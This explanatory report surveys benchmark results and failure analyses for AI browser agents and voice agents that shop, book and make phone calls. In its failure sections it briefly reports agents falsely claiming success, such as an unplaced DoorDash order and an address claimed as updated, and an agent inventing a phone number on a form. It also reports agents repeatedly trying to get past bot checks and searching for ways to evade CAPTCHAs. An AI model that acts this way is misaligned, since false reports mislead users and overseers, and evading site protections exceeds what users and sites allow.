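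Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 33.3%, followed by Qwen 3.5 with 26.1% and GLM-5 with 24.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks. Sonnet completed 10 of 16 shopping tasks but only 2 of 13 travel tasks and none of the 8 job applications. It typically took about ten minutes per task, compared with four and a half for a person. Its model fees averaged $7.51 per task, which is hard to justify for a small purchase such as a $15 lunch, even when it succeeds.

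GPT-5.4's low score reflects its tendency to stop early more than a lack of skill. It ended the run itself on 85 of the 153 tasks, and its median run had only four browser actions. All the models ran in the same general-purpose agent software, OpenClaw, and GPT-5.4 might have kept going in software OpenAI designed for it.

### Scores for the models of autumn 2026

The models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in September are well ahead of those that Zhang and colleagues tested in April. The first three rows of the table below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The last row comes from Browserbase, which provides browsers for agents, as reported in Tabbit's *Claude Fable 5.1 Official Release* (2026).

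| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer, offline tasks, partial credit) | 72.6% | – | 70.2% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 31.4% | 26.9% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure information) | 91.5% | – | 90.8% |
| Browserbase's hardest browser test | – | 82% | 74% |

OpenAI's three rows are poor guides to how well agents buy or book things on consumer websites. Its OSWorld tasks run without internet access. Agents earn partial credit for unfinished tasks, so Astra's score of 72.6% is not the share of tasks it completed. OpenAI also reports the highest score a model reached at any effort setting, and that setting may be slower and more expensive than the default.

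*EverydayBench* (November 2026) tests agents on 77 everyday tasks on the live web. Each task's writer set the success criteria beforehand but allowed more than one good answer, as a user would when asking for a suitable hotel. The best of 23 agent configurations passed 42 tasks (54.55%). With so few tasks, luck alone could move that figure by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

Agents get similar results on office paperwork. Researchers at Stanford built a test of medical administration in simulated systems, including two insurers' portals and a fax service. Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* shows Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the lead on this test at 51.9%.

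Agents scored higher in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (June 2026), where the tasks suited them better. Anthropic's agent averaged about 85% across ten kinds of site, and OpenAI's averaged about 83%. Anthropic's agent did best on chat, email and code, scoring more than 90% on each, and it scored 79% on both calendars and housing searches.

An agent of late 2026 would probably beat Sonnet 4.6's 33.3% success rate on the real purchases and bookings. In June, the results page for Stagehand, Browserbase's framework for building browser agents, showed a failure rate of 33% for Sonnet 4.6 and 9% for the newer Fable 5. The gain on live purchases may be smaller, because some of Sonnet's failures came from sites that refuse automated visitors, whichever model they use.

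### Why one agent gets different scores

Claude Fable 5 scored 91% in Browserbase's Stagehand results, 57% in the same company's hardest browser test and 80% in a test by Browser Use. Both companies sell to people who build browser agents, and each chose its own tasks. The scores differ partly because some tasks were harder, but four other causes recur across the published tests.

A model's score depends partly on the software around it. GPT-5 scored 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web with one agent framework and 32.0% with another, according to *Online Mind2Web*, the Princeton project's results page. Steel advises readers to treat every score as the result of a whole system, including its prompt and retry policy.

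**Blocked and outdated tasks.** Live sites change, and some block agents. When Xue and colleagues rechecked 650 tasks from an older collection, 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. Researchers usually drop such tasks, which can raise scores. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that one agent's WebVoyager score rose from 60.3% to 69.2% after the researchers removed 107 of the 643 tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, removing 20 of 300 tasks raised the score only from 25.7% to 26.1%.

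*PersonaCUABench* (2026) likewise leaves out 12 live tasks because the site blocked automated access or failed to load. This is fair for comparing agents because, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out, failures on live sites mix what the agent couldn't do with what the site didn't allow. But a user who wants an apartment from one particular site doesn't get it whether the agent or the site is at fault, so a success rate that includes the blocked tasks better reflects what she can expect.

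Measured success rates depend on the grader. Someone has to decide in advance which final states a state check will accept, so a strict check rejects good work that ends in a state nobody listed. Xue and colleagues cite a set of WebArena runs by Claude 3.7 in which the official rules passed 30.8% and human graders passed 55.1%. Model judges can be strict too, although they have a reputation for leniency. On Online-Mind2Web, human graders passed 56.3% of Claude 3.7's runs, while Xue and colleagues' own judging method passed 59.7% of the same runs with GPT-4o and 47.3% with o4-mini.

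A high agreement rate can also hide complete disagreement about which runs succeeded. In the test of real purchases, the judge and a human reviewer agreed on 85% of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, which means they disagreed on 23. The judge passed 10 runs and the human passed 13, which also adds up to 23. Unless the published figures contain an error, they didn't pass any of the same runs. For Sonnet 4.6, the same arithmetic leaves 47 runs that both passed, so its score is much more trustworthy.

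A developer that grades its own agent can choose the test, the settings and the judge, and can leave out bad results. Even honest choices can make scores hard to compare. Anthropic used modified tasks and grading for OSWorld 2.0 when it launched Fable 5.1, while OpenAI used the official settings for the Claude scores in its table, so a reader who compared numbers from the two companies' launch materials would be comparing results from different tests.

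### What goes wrong

In 2025, Xue and colleagues classified Operator's failures on Online-Mind2Web by hand. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues did the same for 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs, tagging a few with more than one cause. The two samples show different patterns of failure, largely because Online-Mind2Web leaves out sites with strong bot protection and seldom requires the agent to submit anything.

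Mistakes with filters and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's failures. It had particular trouble with numbers and dates. For example, a user might ask for a hotel under $150 on certain dates, and the agent might set the wrong price range or never apply the filter. The result often looks fine at a glance because the page still shows hotels.

In the newer sample, 4 of the 26 runs were marked as ending with the wrong version of a product. At least one of those looks like a grading mistake. The user wanted a Big Mac and a 20-piece McNuggets from DoorDash, and Sonnet put both in the cart. The judge objected because the person who did the task first had ordered two 10-piece boxes. Failing the run was still correct, because Sonnet never completed the checkout.

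Agents also fail by misreading the page or getting lost. Navigation errors accounted for another 19.6% of Operator's failures. Some agents get stuck on an awkward control and repeat the same actions. Sonnet took 1,204 actions on Airbnb before time ran out, and 3 of the 26 failures were loops of this kind. In a task to set up a meeting poll, Gemini 3 Flash got the same error for a wrongly formatted command on 125 of its 163 turns.

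Finding the right item is often easier than completing the task. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* scores exploration, roughly whether the agent found what the task called for, separately from the final result. On shopping sites, Anthropic's agent explored successfully 98.9% of the time but completed only 82.8% of the tasks. In housing searches, it explored successfully 82.8% of the time and completed 79.4% of the tasks, so most of the failures there came during exploration.

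**Blocked access.** Bot checks stopped Sonnet in 8 of the 26 failures, and login or sign-up pages stopped it in 5. An agent's response to a block can make things worse. GLM-5 was supposed to apply for an apartment on Zillow but met a "Press & Hold" check, which it recognised as a barrier to automated visitors. After many attempts to get past it, the agent went to a different rental site, typed in a search and stopped. Skyvern describes an agent that searched Google for ways to evade CAPTCHAs. A user may not want an agent to do either of these things, particularly on a site where she could lose her account.

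In 7 of the 26 failures, Sonnet did most of the work but never submitted it. The researchers describe this as hesitation before the final step, but their main example looks more like a crash or a cut-off. Sonnet had put a cleanser and a serum in the basket at a cosmetics shop and was halfway through typing the street address when the run ended. Other models ran out of time, as GLM-5 did on 69 of its 153 tasks.

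The label "gave up early" can also hide why a run failed. The automatic report in *Eval Analysis Summary* applied it to 10 of 13 failures, although most of those runs stopped because an upload tool was missing. Many consumer products also deliberately stop just before "Place order" so the user can confirm, so a test that counts every such stop as a failure will give a careful agent a lower score.

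**Reporting success that did not happen.** On the DoorDash order, Sonnet said both items were correct and went on to the checkout, but its browser's request lacked the cart's identification number, so no order would have gone through. Skyvern found that false success was one of the two main causes of failure in writing tasks. Typically, an agent clicked "Submit" and assumed it was done, when a CAPTCHA had appeared. Zhang and colleagues don't count this as a separate category, so its share of failures among newer agents is unclear. It is also the failure that bad grading is most likely to miss. The form tests in *Eval Analysis Summary* judged success from the agent's own report, so a false report could have passed.

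Invented details are equally hard to spot. Sonnet made up a phone number on a form for the charity Make-A-Wish, an error similar to the one with the runner's emergency contact. But here the judge had a full recording of the session and still passed the run.

Many errands begin with research, which is where agents lost the most points in *EverydayBench*. The strongest agents most often lost a point because they claimed more than their cited page supported. For example, an agent might tell the user that a hotel's parking is free when the hotel's page only mentions parking. Cheaper agents also left out required files and failed to look into things the user needed.

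### How small errors add up

A long task gives an agent many chances to make one of these mistakes. Suppose that each step succeeds 98% of the time, that every step has to succeed, and that the agent never repairs an error. The chance of completing n steps is then:

P(success) = 0.98^n

If each step has an independent 98% chance of success and any mistake fails the task, an agent would finish 82% of 10-step tasks, 55% of 30-step tasks and 13% of 100-step tasks. To finish 90% of 30-step tasks, it would need to succeed on about 99.65% of steps, or make roughly one mistake in 285.

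Real agents repair some of their errors. If an agent catches and fixes half its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 98% to 99%, and it completes 74% of 30-step tasks instead of 55%. Many mistakes also do no lasting harm, such as opening the wrong menu and closing it again.

The formula also assumes that all steps are equally hard. If 29 steps of a 30-step task never fail and one, perhaps a date picker, works 40% of the time, the average is still 98% per step, but the agent completes the task only 40% of the time. Differences between tasks, by contrast, raise the completion rate above the formula's estimate. If half of all 30-step tasks consist of steps that never fail, and the other half of steps that work 96% of the time, the average per step is again 98%, but the agent completes 65% of the tasks.

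The scores on Online-Mind2Web suggest that longer tasks have harder steps as well as more of them. Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks, which took a person five steps or fewer. If they had all taken five steps, its success rate would be about 98% per step, and at that rate it should have completed 67% of 20-step tasks. Its overall score implies that it completed only about 43% of the medium and hard tasks, even though 143 of those 217 tasks took a person just 6 to 10 steps.

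The number of steps a task takes isn't fixed in advance. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 browser actions on the real purchases and bookings it completed, and 120 on those it failed. Long runs fail partly because they give the agent more chances to make mistakes, but many are long because something has already gone wrong and the agent is still trying to recover.

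## How an agent conducts a phone call

A voice agent has to decide as much as it can before a call and handle the rest at the speed of conversation. A web page usually waits while an agent works out its next step, but a restaurant host will ask whether anyone is there after a few seconds of silence, and may be serving someone else at the same time.

### The brief and the dialling

A user might want a table for five at seven on Friday, with room for a stroller. Before the call, she gives the agent a brief, which sets the limits on what it may accept. A booking needs a brief because the host can make a counteroffer, while a question about opening hours hardly needs one because any answer completes the job. GeekRadar suggests deciding in advance on a second-choice time, such as 7:30, and on whether an outdoor table would be better than no booking. If the agent has to end the call to ask the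 user, the table may be gone by the time it calls back.

A user may think an AI agent is making her call when a person is. Meta's own staff raised privacy concerns about the contractors who placed some of Muse's calls, according to Stanciuc (2026). The user's instructions for a call can include a name, a phone number and the reason for a doctor's appointment, and she might write them differently if she knew a stranger would read them.

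### Working out who answered

A human caller can usually tell at once whether a person or a recording has picked up. Call centres have long used software for this, known as answering machine detection. It returns only "human" or "machine", because its purpose is to stop staff wasting time on machines. A voice agent also needs to know what kind of machine has answered. Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026), in *FEND*, sort the far end, meaning whoever or whatever answers, into four classes:

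- With a live person, the agent should carry on the conversation.
- With voicemail or an answering machine, it should leave a message and hang up.
- With a phone menu (IVR), it should stay on the line. This class covers any automated system that speaks for an organisation, including queue announcements and recorded opening hours.
- With an AI callee, an automated assistant that answers for an individual and can converse, it should introduce itself and explain the call. The assistant may then put it through.

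Researchers at Observe.AI labelled 1,000 randomly chosen calls placed by the company's voice agents. A person answered 48.1%, voicemail 44.6%, an AI 6.9% and a phone menu 0.4%. The small share of phone menus suggests that the agents were mostly calling individuals. Gemini calls only businesses, so it will reach many more menus and probably far fewer of the assistants that screen calls on personal phones.

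FEND runs a separate detector for each kind of evidence. The times below are median times from when the call was answered, for calls in which the detector found evidence.

| Evidence | Label | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The beep after a greeting: one steady, pure tone | Voicemail | 8.9 s |
| A stock phrase such as "after the tone" | Voicemail | 3.2 s |
| Wording that a language model recognises as a mailbox's | Voicemail | 8.9 s |
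| Wording that a language model recognises as an organisation's recording | Phone menu | – |
| Fast speech with very short gaps between words | AI callee | 2.0 s |

The last detector relies on timing because an AI callee has no fixed script to recognise. Synthesised speech lacks the pauses people make to think and breathe. The researchers also tried to identify AI voices by their sound, using five measurements. Four differed so much between two collections of human speech that they evidently reflected differences in the recordings, and the fifth was too weak to use.

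The software assumes that a person has answered unless a detector finds evidence otherwise. It collects evidence for 20 seconds. If detectors disagree, it ranks voicemail first, then phone menu, then AI callee, because evidence for the higher-ranked ones is less likely to arise by accident. A beep is nearly conclusive evidence of voicemail, but fast, even speech can come from a recorded greeting as well as an AI. The agent can talk during those 20 seconds, and in some of the sampled calls it introduced itself and got a reply. Deciding sooner reduces accuracy. On a public set of recordings, FEND was right 94.3% of the time after 5 seconds and 98.2% after 15, with no improvement after that.

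The researchers tested the whole system on 501 of their own calls. It mislabelled 7 of the 241 people, or 2.9%, though with a sample this size the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 6%. It labelled three of the seven as voicemail, which would lead an agent to read out a message and hang up on them. Older software can be much worse. Asterisk, a widely used open-source telephone system, mistook 65.8% of the people in the public recordings for machines at its standard settings and 29.8% after tuning. It treats a greeting longer than a short "Hello?" as a recording.

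FEND is much weaker at recognising other AIs. It identified 16 of 35 AI callees, a recall of 0.457, and labelled 18 of the other 19 as voicemail. In those 18 cases, the agent would leave a message with an assistant that might have put the call through.

Most of these misses come from ranking voicemail above AI callees. The published figures imply that the reverse order would find 32 of the 35 AI callees but mislabel 88 of the 223 voicemails as AIs, lowering overall accuracy from 93.8% to 79.6%. It would correctly identify 16 more AI callees and 87 fewer voicemails. That makes sense only if getting past one call screener matters more than avoiding about five botched voicemail messages, as it might to a user trying to reach a particular plumber.

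Calls to businesses would be a harder test in some ways. The 501 calls contained only two phone menus, and FEND recognised one. It did better on the public recordings, where it found 93.8% of the menus in two of three runs without mistaking a person for one. The timing detector needs at least four words, and only 62 of the 481 people in the full sample opened with that many. A receptionist's practised greeting, such as "Good evening, Rossi's, how can I help you?", has enough words but perhaps few pauses, so more people could be mislabelled as AI. Kumar and colleagues don't know how the error rates vary with accent.

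### Menus and holds

At a phone menu, the agent listens to the options, picks the one that best fits its task, and presses a key or says the answer. Google's older Direct My Call feature showed the user a transcript of the menu. On the Pixel 11, Gemini chooses the options itself. The user can join the call at any point and must step in for anything involving health information, according to Chen's *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling* (2026).

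Phone menus and voicemail greetings can sound alike, particularly in the first few words. On the public recordings, FEND's language-model detector misclassified 7 of 92 menus as voicemail. Three of these errors were understandable, including two on hold queues that invited callers to leave a message instead of waiting. The other four came from transcript fragments such as "Your call...", which could begin either a menu or a voicemail greeting. An agent that acts on such a fragment may start leaving a message while it is still in a queue.

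While on hold, the agent has to ignore the music and recorded apologies but notice immediately when a person picks up. Some hold music contains steady tones that resemble a voicemail beep. The researchers therefore tested their beep detector on about 65,000 clips with no beep, including hold music, and chose settings that gave a false alarm on 0.33% of them. Even a rare error becomes more likely over a long hold. Each detector keeps running after it has found something, because a person can take over from a recording at any moment.

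Google's Hold for Me feature waits on hold but leaves the conversation to the user. According to Google, the phone shows a transcript while it waits, then rings and vibrates when a representative comes on the line. The representative hears a short notice about the recording and the customer who is about to join. A user who has left the phone in another room may lose their place in the queue. An agent that talks to the representative itself avoids this problem, provided its instructions cover what the representative will ask.

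### Two ways to build a voice agent

Developers can build a voice agent as a chain of three parts. Speech recognition turns the other person's words into text, a language model reads the text and writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. The alternative is a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio directly.

**Delay.** In a chain, the delays add up. An agent might wait 0.5 seconds to be sure the host has finished, then need 0.4 seconds for the language model to produce its first words and 0.2 seconds for the synthesiser, so the host hears nothing for 1.1 seconds. Developers can shorten this by starting each stage before the previous one has finished. A speech-to-speech model avoids the two conversions but still takes time to reply. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested such models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and measured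 average delays of 0.90 to 1.15 seconds. These averages combine the time a model took to reply with the time it took to stop talking when interrupted.

The models in that test answered calls from simulated customers instead of placing them, but listening and timing matter just as much in both roles. The models were released between December 2025 and February 2026, so current ones are probably better.

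**Reasoning.** A browser agent can think for a minute before it clicks, but a minute of silence will end most phone calls. On clear audio, the best speech-to-speech model completed nearly as many tasks as a text model that answered without reasoning first, and far fewer than one that did reason. This suggests that much of the shortfall comes from having to answer at once. A chain lets the developer choose a stronger language model, but the host still has to wait while it thinks. The agent can fill a few seconds by saying "let me check". Ray and colleagues tested no chains and list that comparison as future work, so their results don't show which design handles calls better.

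The chain has a clearer advantage in control because each reply exists as text before anyone hears it. Ordinary software can compare the text with the brief and block a reply containing a time the user hasn't approved. The speech-to-speech models in the test supplied a transcript alongside the audio, which is useful as a record but arrives too late to stop a sentence. Text can also make a system easier to extend. FEND's two language-model detectors run inside the model that conducts the conversation, so they need no additional model calls.

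Working from text also has drawbacks. If speech recognition turns "fifteen" into "fifty", the language model receives only "fifty", with no sign of the error. A transcript also loses the reluctance in a drawn-out "yes". A speech-to-speech model can, in principle, pick up such cues.

Real products may mix the two designs. Even the early Duplex used features of the audio itself alongside its speech-recognition output, according to ITPro's *A look at Duplex, Google's creepy AI chatbot*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* that Gemini 4 models now handle the understanding, planning and conversation. GeekRadar adds that specialised audio and timing models work with Gemini to help the agent judge when to let the other person speak.

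### Taking turns

When a restaurant host goes quiet, she may have finished speaking or she may be looking in the reservations book. The simplest rule is to treat a fixed length of silence as the end of a turn. With a half-second limit, the agent will interrupt people partway through a phone number, but with a two-second limit it will seem slow every time it speaks. The agent can also use the host's words, since "We could do..." is unfinished however long the pause, while "We could do 7:30" probably invites a reply. In a busy dining room, the agent also has to work out whether a voice belongs to the host or to a customer at the counter.

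A full-duplex system can listen while it speaks, so it can detect when someone talks over it. It then has to decide whether the sound is an interruption or a backchannel, a short sound such as "mm-hmm" that shows attention without taking the turn. The agent should stop for an interruption and keep talking through a backchannel. If it stops, it also needs to track how much the other person heard. For example, if a restaurant host cuts in after "a table for five at seven", the host hasn't yet heard about the stroller the agent was going to mention.

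Ray and colleagues give a timeline of one test call, in which a simulated customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and Google's Gemini Live answers for the shop. Gemini said "Hello!" in the middle of the customer's first sentence. A minute later the customer answered a question slightly early, and Gemini stopped talking but then stayed silent for five seconds. When the customer said "Give me a moment" to someone else, Gemini replied, "Sure, take your time."

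These are the averages for the three companies' models, with background noise, varied accents and interruptions:

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied, or stopped talking, when it should have | 100% | 69% | 83% |
| Interruptions per 100 customer turns | 14 | 21 | 84 |
| Ignored sounds that needed no response | 6% | 54% | 57% |

OpenAI's 100% is less impressive given its 6%, because the model reacted to nearly everything, including coughs, backchannels and remarks to other people, and so hardly ever missed a real turn. Google's model ignored more of the irrelevant sounds but also failed to respond to much of what the customer said to it. Changing a model's sensitivity to sound reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the model has to get better at telling what a sound means.

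### When "mm-hmm" sounds like yes

Later in the jigsaw call, Gemini began to ask, "Would you like to exchange it for one of those?" The customer said "mm-hmm" during the first word. That couldn't have been an answer, because the customer hadn't heard the question yet, so Gemini was right to keep talking. But a transcript that puts overlapping speech on separate lines could place the "mm-hmm" after the complete question, where it would look like consent. Chains are especially likely to make this mistake if the language model receives the words without their timing.

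An agent may mistake a listening noise for a yes. If a restaurant host murmurs "mm-hmm" while typing, just as the agent asks whether there is room for a stroller, the agent may report that there is. The host can make the same mistake. If she mentions a no-show charge of $25 per person and the agent makes an encouraging noise, she may take it as acceptance and complete the booking. TechRadar's *Android user?* described in 2018 how the early Duplex produced pauses and "uh-huhs", which made it sound more like a human caller.

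An agent can reduce the risk of mistaking a backchannel, such as "mm-hmm", for agreement by accepting only a clear answer that comes after the whole question. It should also avoid backchannels while the other person is stating a price or a condition, because they could be heard as a yes. A reply such as "I'd need to check that with her" is less natural but clearer.

### The read-back and the report

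Before hanging up, the agent should repeat the whole agreement (Friday at 7:30, indoors, five people, room for a stroller, under the name Alvarez) and wait for a yes. This gives the host a chance to correct a wrong day or number. It can also reveal whether the agent has booked a table or only joined the waiting list, since "I've put you down" could mean either. The agent should spell back names and email addresses, because the speech-to-speech models in the τ-Voice test often got them wrong even after the customer had spelled them letter by letter.

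The user then receives a summary of the call, and with Gemini a transcript as well. After booking on a website, an agent can open the user's account and check that the reservation is there. A telephone booking may exist only in the restaurant's own system or in a paper diary, where neither the agent nor the user can check it. The transcript is better evidence than the summary, which is the agent's interpretation of the call, but the transcript can still contain a mishearing that misled the agent. A text message from the restaurant is more reliable than either because it shows what the restaurant believes it agreed to.

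### When another AI answers

The 69 AI callees in FEND's sample provide some evidence about calls between two AIs. All were call screeners, apparently from a single product, that ask who is calling and why before deciding whether to put the call through. In 17 of the calls, the screener worked the agent's introduction into its reply, which a recorded greeting couldn't do. These exchanges are short and have an obvious goal, and the agent can do little more than give its name and purpose.

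A call to a restaurant's AI receptionist would be longer and might involve negotiation. Kumar and colleagues found no such calls in their sample, and their classes don't quite fit an AI receptionist. It speaks for an organisation, so by their definition it belongs with phone menus, but it converses like an AI callee. They leave open what an agent should do once it recognises another AI, because the answer depends on whose interests the call serves.

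When two agents talk by phone and wait the same amount of time after a silence, they may both start speaking, both stop and then both start again. People get out of this quickly because their timing varies, and adding a small random delay would help agents do the same. Calls between agents also need a time limit, because neither agent will hang up out of boredom when the call stops making progress. A typed booking function would avoid these problems, but the calling agent would first have to discover that the restaurant offers one.

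τ-Voice is the closest thing to a test of a longer call, because its customers were also AI. However, they were designed to behave like people and received the other side's words as text, so the test doesn't measure how well a calling agent understands speech. In one call, the AI answering for the company said "I've updated your shipping address" without having changed anything. An agent calling for a user could have read the new address back, received a clear yes and reported success while the order still had the old address.

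## How often voice agents complete the task, and why they fail

A call can sound successful even if the agent never changed the order, so the most informative tests of voice agents check the company's records afterwards. Ray and colleagues did this for 278 customer-service tasks: 114 for a shop, 114 for a phone company and 50 for an airline. A simulated caller might want to return one item and exchange another, then change her mind partway through. The agent has to work out what she wants, follow the company's rules and make the changes with software tools. The agent passes if the database ends up in the right state and it has told the caller what she needed to know.

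### The gap between text and voice

The tasks came from an older text-only test, so the voice and text results can be compared directly. In text, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks when it could reason before each reply. Of the three voice models, xAI's completed 51%, OpenAI's 49% and Google's 31% on clean audio, where callers had American accents and there was no background noise or interruption. Realistic audio added other accents, street noise, dropouts, coughs and interruptions, and the rates fell to 38%, 35% and 26%, respectively.

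Speech lowers completion rates more on some tasks than on others. OpenAI's voice model completed 71% of the shop tasks on clean audio, close to the 76% that GPT-4.1 completed in writing without reasoning first. The phone-company tasks were much harder to do without reasoning. GPT-4.1 completed only 34% of them in writing, while GPT-5 completed 90%. The best voice model completed 58%, and OpenAI's completed 28%. A voice agent that has to answer within a second or so therefore falls furthest behind text agents on problems that require reasoning.

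Those were all speech-to-speech models. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) also tested chains of separate speech and language models, using 213 scenarios in airline, human-resources and IT support. The best chain left the database in the right state 73.6% of the time and the best speech-to-speech model 73.9%, while the weakest system of each kind did so about 34% of the time. The choice of models therefore affected the results much more than the choice between the two designs.

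Timing depended on the design. On a turn-taking scale from 0 to 1, the three speech-to-speech models scored 0.82 or 0.83 and the seven chains between 0.28 and 0.58. The three most accurate chains took more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to look something up. Two faster chains replied in under 2.7 seconds but completed fewer tasks.

### Accents and noise

To find out what made realistic audio so difficult, Ray and colleagues repeated the shop tasks with one complication at a time.

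| Shop tasks completed | Clean | With noise | With accents | With interruptions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 45% | 40% | 44% | 33% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 71% | 67% | 60% | 57% | 45% |
| xAI | 48% | 46% | 30% | 52% | 39% |

Accents reduced task completion the most on average, but almost all of the drop came from two models. xAI's model lost 18 percentage points and OpenAI's lost 11, while Google's lost one. The small differences in the table are weak evidence, because chance can easily shift a comparison between two runs of 114 tasks by ten points. For example, xAI's model did better with all three complications than with accents alone, which is hard to explain except by chance.

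Bogavelli and colleagues got a different result with the same OpenAI model, GPT-Realtime-1.5. When they gave the simulated callers a French accent, none of the speech-to-speech models became significantly less accurate. The chains' task completion rate fell by 10 percentage points on average, and by 19 points when the researchers added coffee shop noise.

The two tests may disagree because Ray and colleagues' accented callers also had different personalities and ways of speaking, so their accents may not have caused the whole drop. The other test used only one French accent, so it is weak evidence of how a model will handle others. Both teams used synthetic voices. Chains look like the riskier choice for callers with strong accents, but a developer would still need to test any speech-to-speech model with the people it will talk to.

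### Newer models and repeated attempts

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, August 2026) reported on 3,825 conversations with five newer models in banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and walking directions. Each model attempted every scenario five times. The table gives the results on noisy telephone audio, along with the error rate for the names, codes and numbers that callers gave to identify themselves.

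| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Errors in identifying details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 49.0% | 69.4% | 14.4% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 43.3% | 65.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 39.8% | 63.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini | 18.8% | 35.8% | 20.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Sonic | 1.1% | 1.9% | 33.3% |

GPT-Realtime-2.1 succeeded on 43.3% of attempts (pass@1). When it tried each scenario three times, it succeeded at least once on 66% of scenarios (pass@3) and all three times on 21.2% (pass^3). If its attempts had been independent, those last two figures would have been 82% and 8%. The difference shows that it tended to fail repeatedly on the same scenarios.

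Completion rates also differed widely between subjects. GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 67% of the travel tasks and 20% of the banking tasks, although the software, scoring and types of conversation were the same. Its overall rate of 43% is therefore of little use to a company choosing an agent for a bank.

*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test from 26 November, included later models from Google and xAI. Between two and seven simulated people shared one voice agent, as a family might in a car. Each person had separate goals and permissions, and the agent had to satisfy all of them in the same session. On tasks that required software tools, GPT-Realtime-2 succeeded 65.4% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Live 65.0% and Grok Voice 3.0 57.6%. These scores are higher than those from August, but the tasks are too different to show how much the models have improved.

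All of the stronger models did worse in larger groups. With four to seven people instead of two or three, the four tool-using models succeeded 20 to 30 percent less often. A phone call usually has one speaker at each end, but an agent may also have to talk to a couple on speakerphone or a receptionist who hands the phone to a manager.

### Good conversation and finished tasks

How smoothly a voice agent converses is a poor indicator of whether it completes the task. In Bhosale and colleagues' test, Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic handled turn-taking respectably and was the best at ignoring irrelevant sounds, but it completed only about 1% of tasks. An agent that rarely does anything will also rarely react to irrelevant sounds. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came third on task completion but last on turn-taking, because it paused to use its tools.

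Sound quality was no better at predicting how many tasks a model completed. All five models scored within about a quarter of a point of one another on an automatic five-point scale. OpenAI's full-size and mini models had the best sound by two other measures, but the full-size model completed 2.3 times as many tasks as the mini.

Bogavelli and colleagues scored accuracy and the caller's experience separately, and no system passed more than half of its conversations on both. A chain built around GPT-5.4 was the most accurate, at 50.4%, but only 0.7% of its conversations met the standard for experience, mainly because it left long silences. GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the best balance, with 47% for accuracy and 57% for experience.

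### Misheard names and failed identity checks

Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls by hand to find the first serious error in each. The agent made that error in 77 calls and the simulated caller made it in 14. Of the agent's errors, 29 were mistakes in reasoning, 26 were mishearings and 12 were false statements, such as claiming to have made a change it hadn't made. In 5 calls the agent stopped responding or misjudged when to speak, and in another 5 it ran out of time.

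The researchers chose these calls from two groups of tasks. Text models could do the first group but most voice models couldn't, and most voice models could do the second only on clean audio. The agent was at fault in 79% of the calls from the first group and 90% from the second, though agents may be at fault in a different share of other failures. The 14 errors by simulated callers suggest the published scores are slightly too low. Bogavelli and colleagues checked their simulated callers automatically and, for four of the systems, had to rerun 12% of the conversations, mostly because the caller had strayed from the assigned goal.

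Identity checks were the main bottleneck in the failures that Ray and colleagues examined, because an agent that can't find the customer's account can't do anything else. Suppose Anna Fosse phones a shop to return a kettle. The agent asks for her name, hears "Anna Foss" and finds no such customer. It asks her to spell the surname, and she says "F, O, S, S, E". A telephone line cuts off most of the high frequencies that distinguish F from S, so the agent hears "S, O, S, S, E", searches for "Sosse" and again finds no one.

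The agent then asks for Anna's email address, which contains the same surname, and gets it wrong for the same reason. While it is apologising, she interrupts to say that she has the order number. The agent stops talking, as it should, but then doesn't reply. Anna waits, asks whether anyone is there and hangs up. The agent never starts the return, which would have taken one simple command.

Small error rates matter because one call may depend on several details. Together, the five models in DuplexWorld got 17.1% of callers' identifying details wrong. At that rate, an agent that needs a name, a phone number and a booking code would get all three right only 57% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Asking the caller to repeat a detail can help, but less so if the same letter is hard to hear each time.

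Ordinary measures of speech recognition can miss small errors that make a task fail. If a transcript has one wrong character in a booking code, nearly every word is right but the code is useless. Bogavelli and colleagues measured accuracy on just the details, such as names, dates and codes. Chains that transcribed fewer than 70% of these correctly completed 37% of tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others. The comparison covered only seven chains, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

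### Silence and too little action

The silence in the kettle example is a common fault, and it also occurred in the earlier jigsaw call. Many of the chains in EVA-Bench often failed to respond to very short remarks or spelled-out letters. This is especially awkward on a business call, where a short remark may be the "yes" that confirms a booking.

An agent can also keep talking but take too few actions. Bhosale and colleagues compared the number of actions an agent took with the number the task required. Taking too few predicted failure better than any of their other measures of how a conversation went. Nova 2 Sonic took too few actions in 58–95% of its conversations, depending on the business setting.

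The other four models more often took too many actions, exceeding the ideal number in at least half of their business conversations. An extra search may delay the caller by only a few seconds. But in the travel setting, where the right response was most often to change nothing, the models that took too many actions took two to three times the ideal number.

### Successes that hide a mistake

An agent can update the database correctly and still handle the call badly. In EVA-Bench, GPT-Realtime-1.5 reached the right final state in 73.9% of conversations, but only 46.7% of all conversations also met the standards for keeping to the facts and rules and for speaking important details correctly. In the 27% that reached the right state but fell short of those standards, the agent may have skipped a confirmation that the company required, or made the right booking but misstated a fee, which could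 leave the caller with an unexpected charge.

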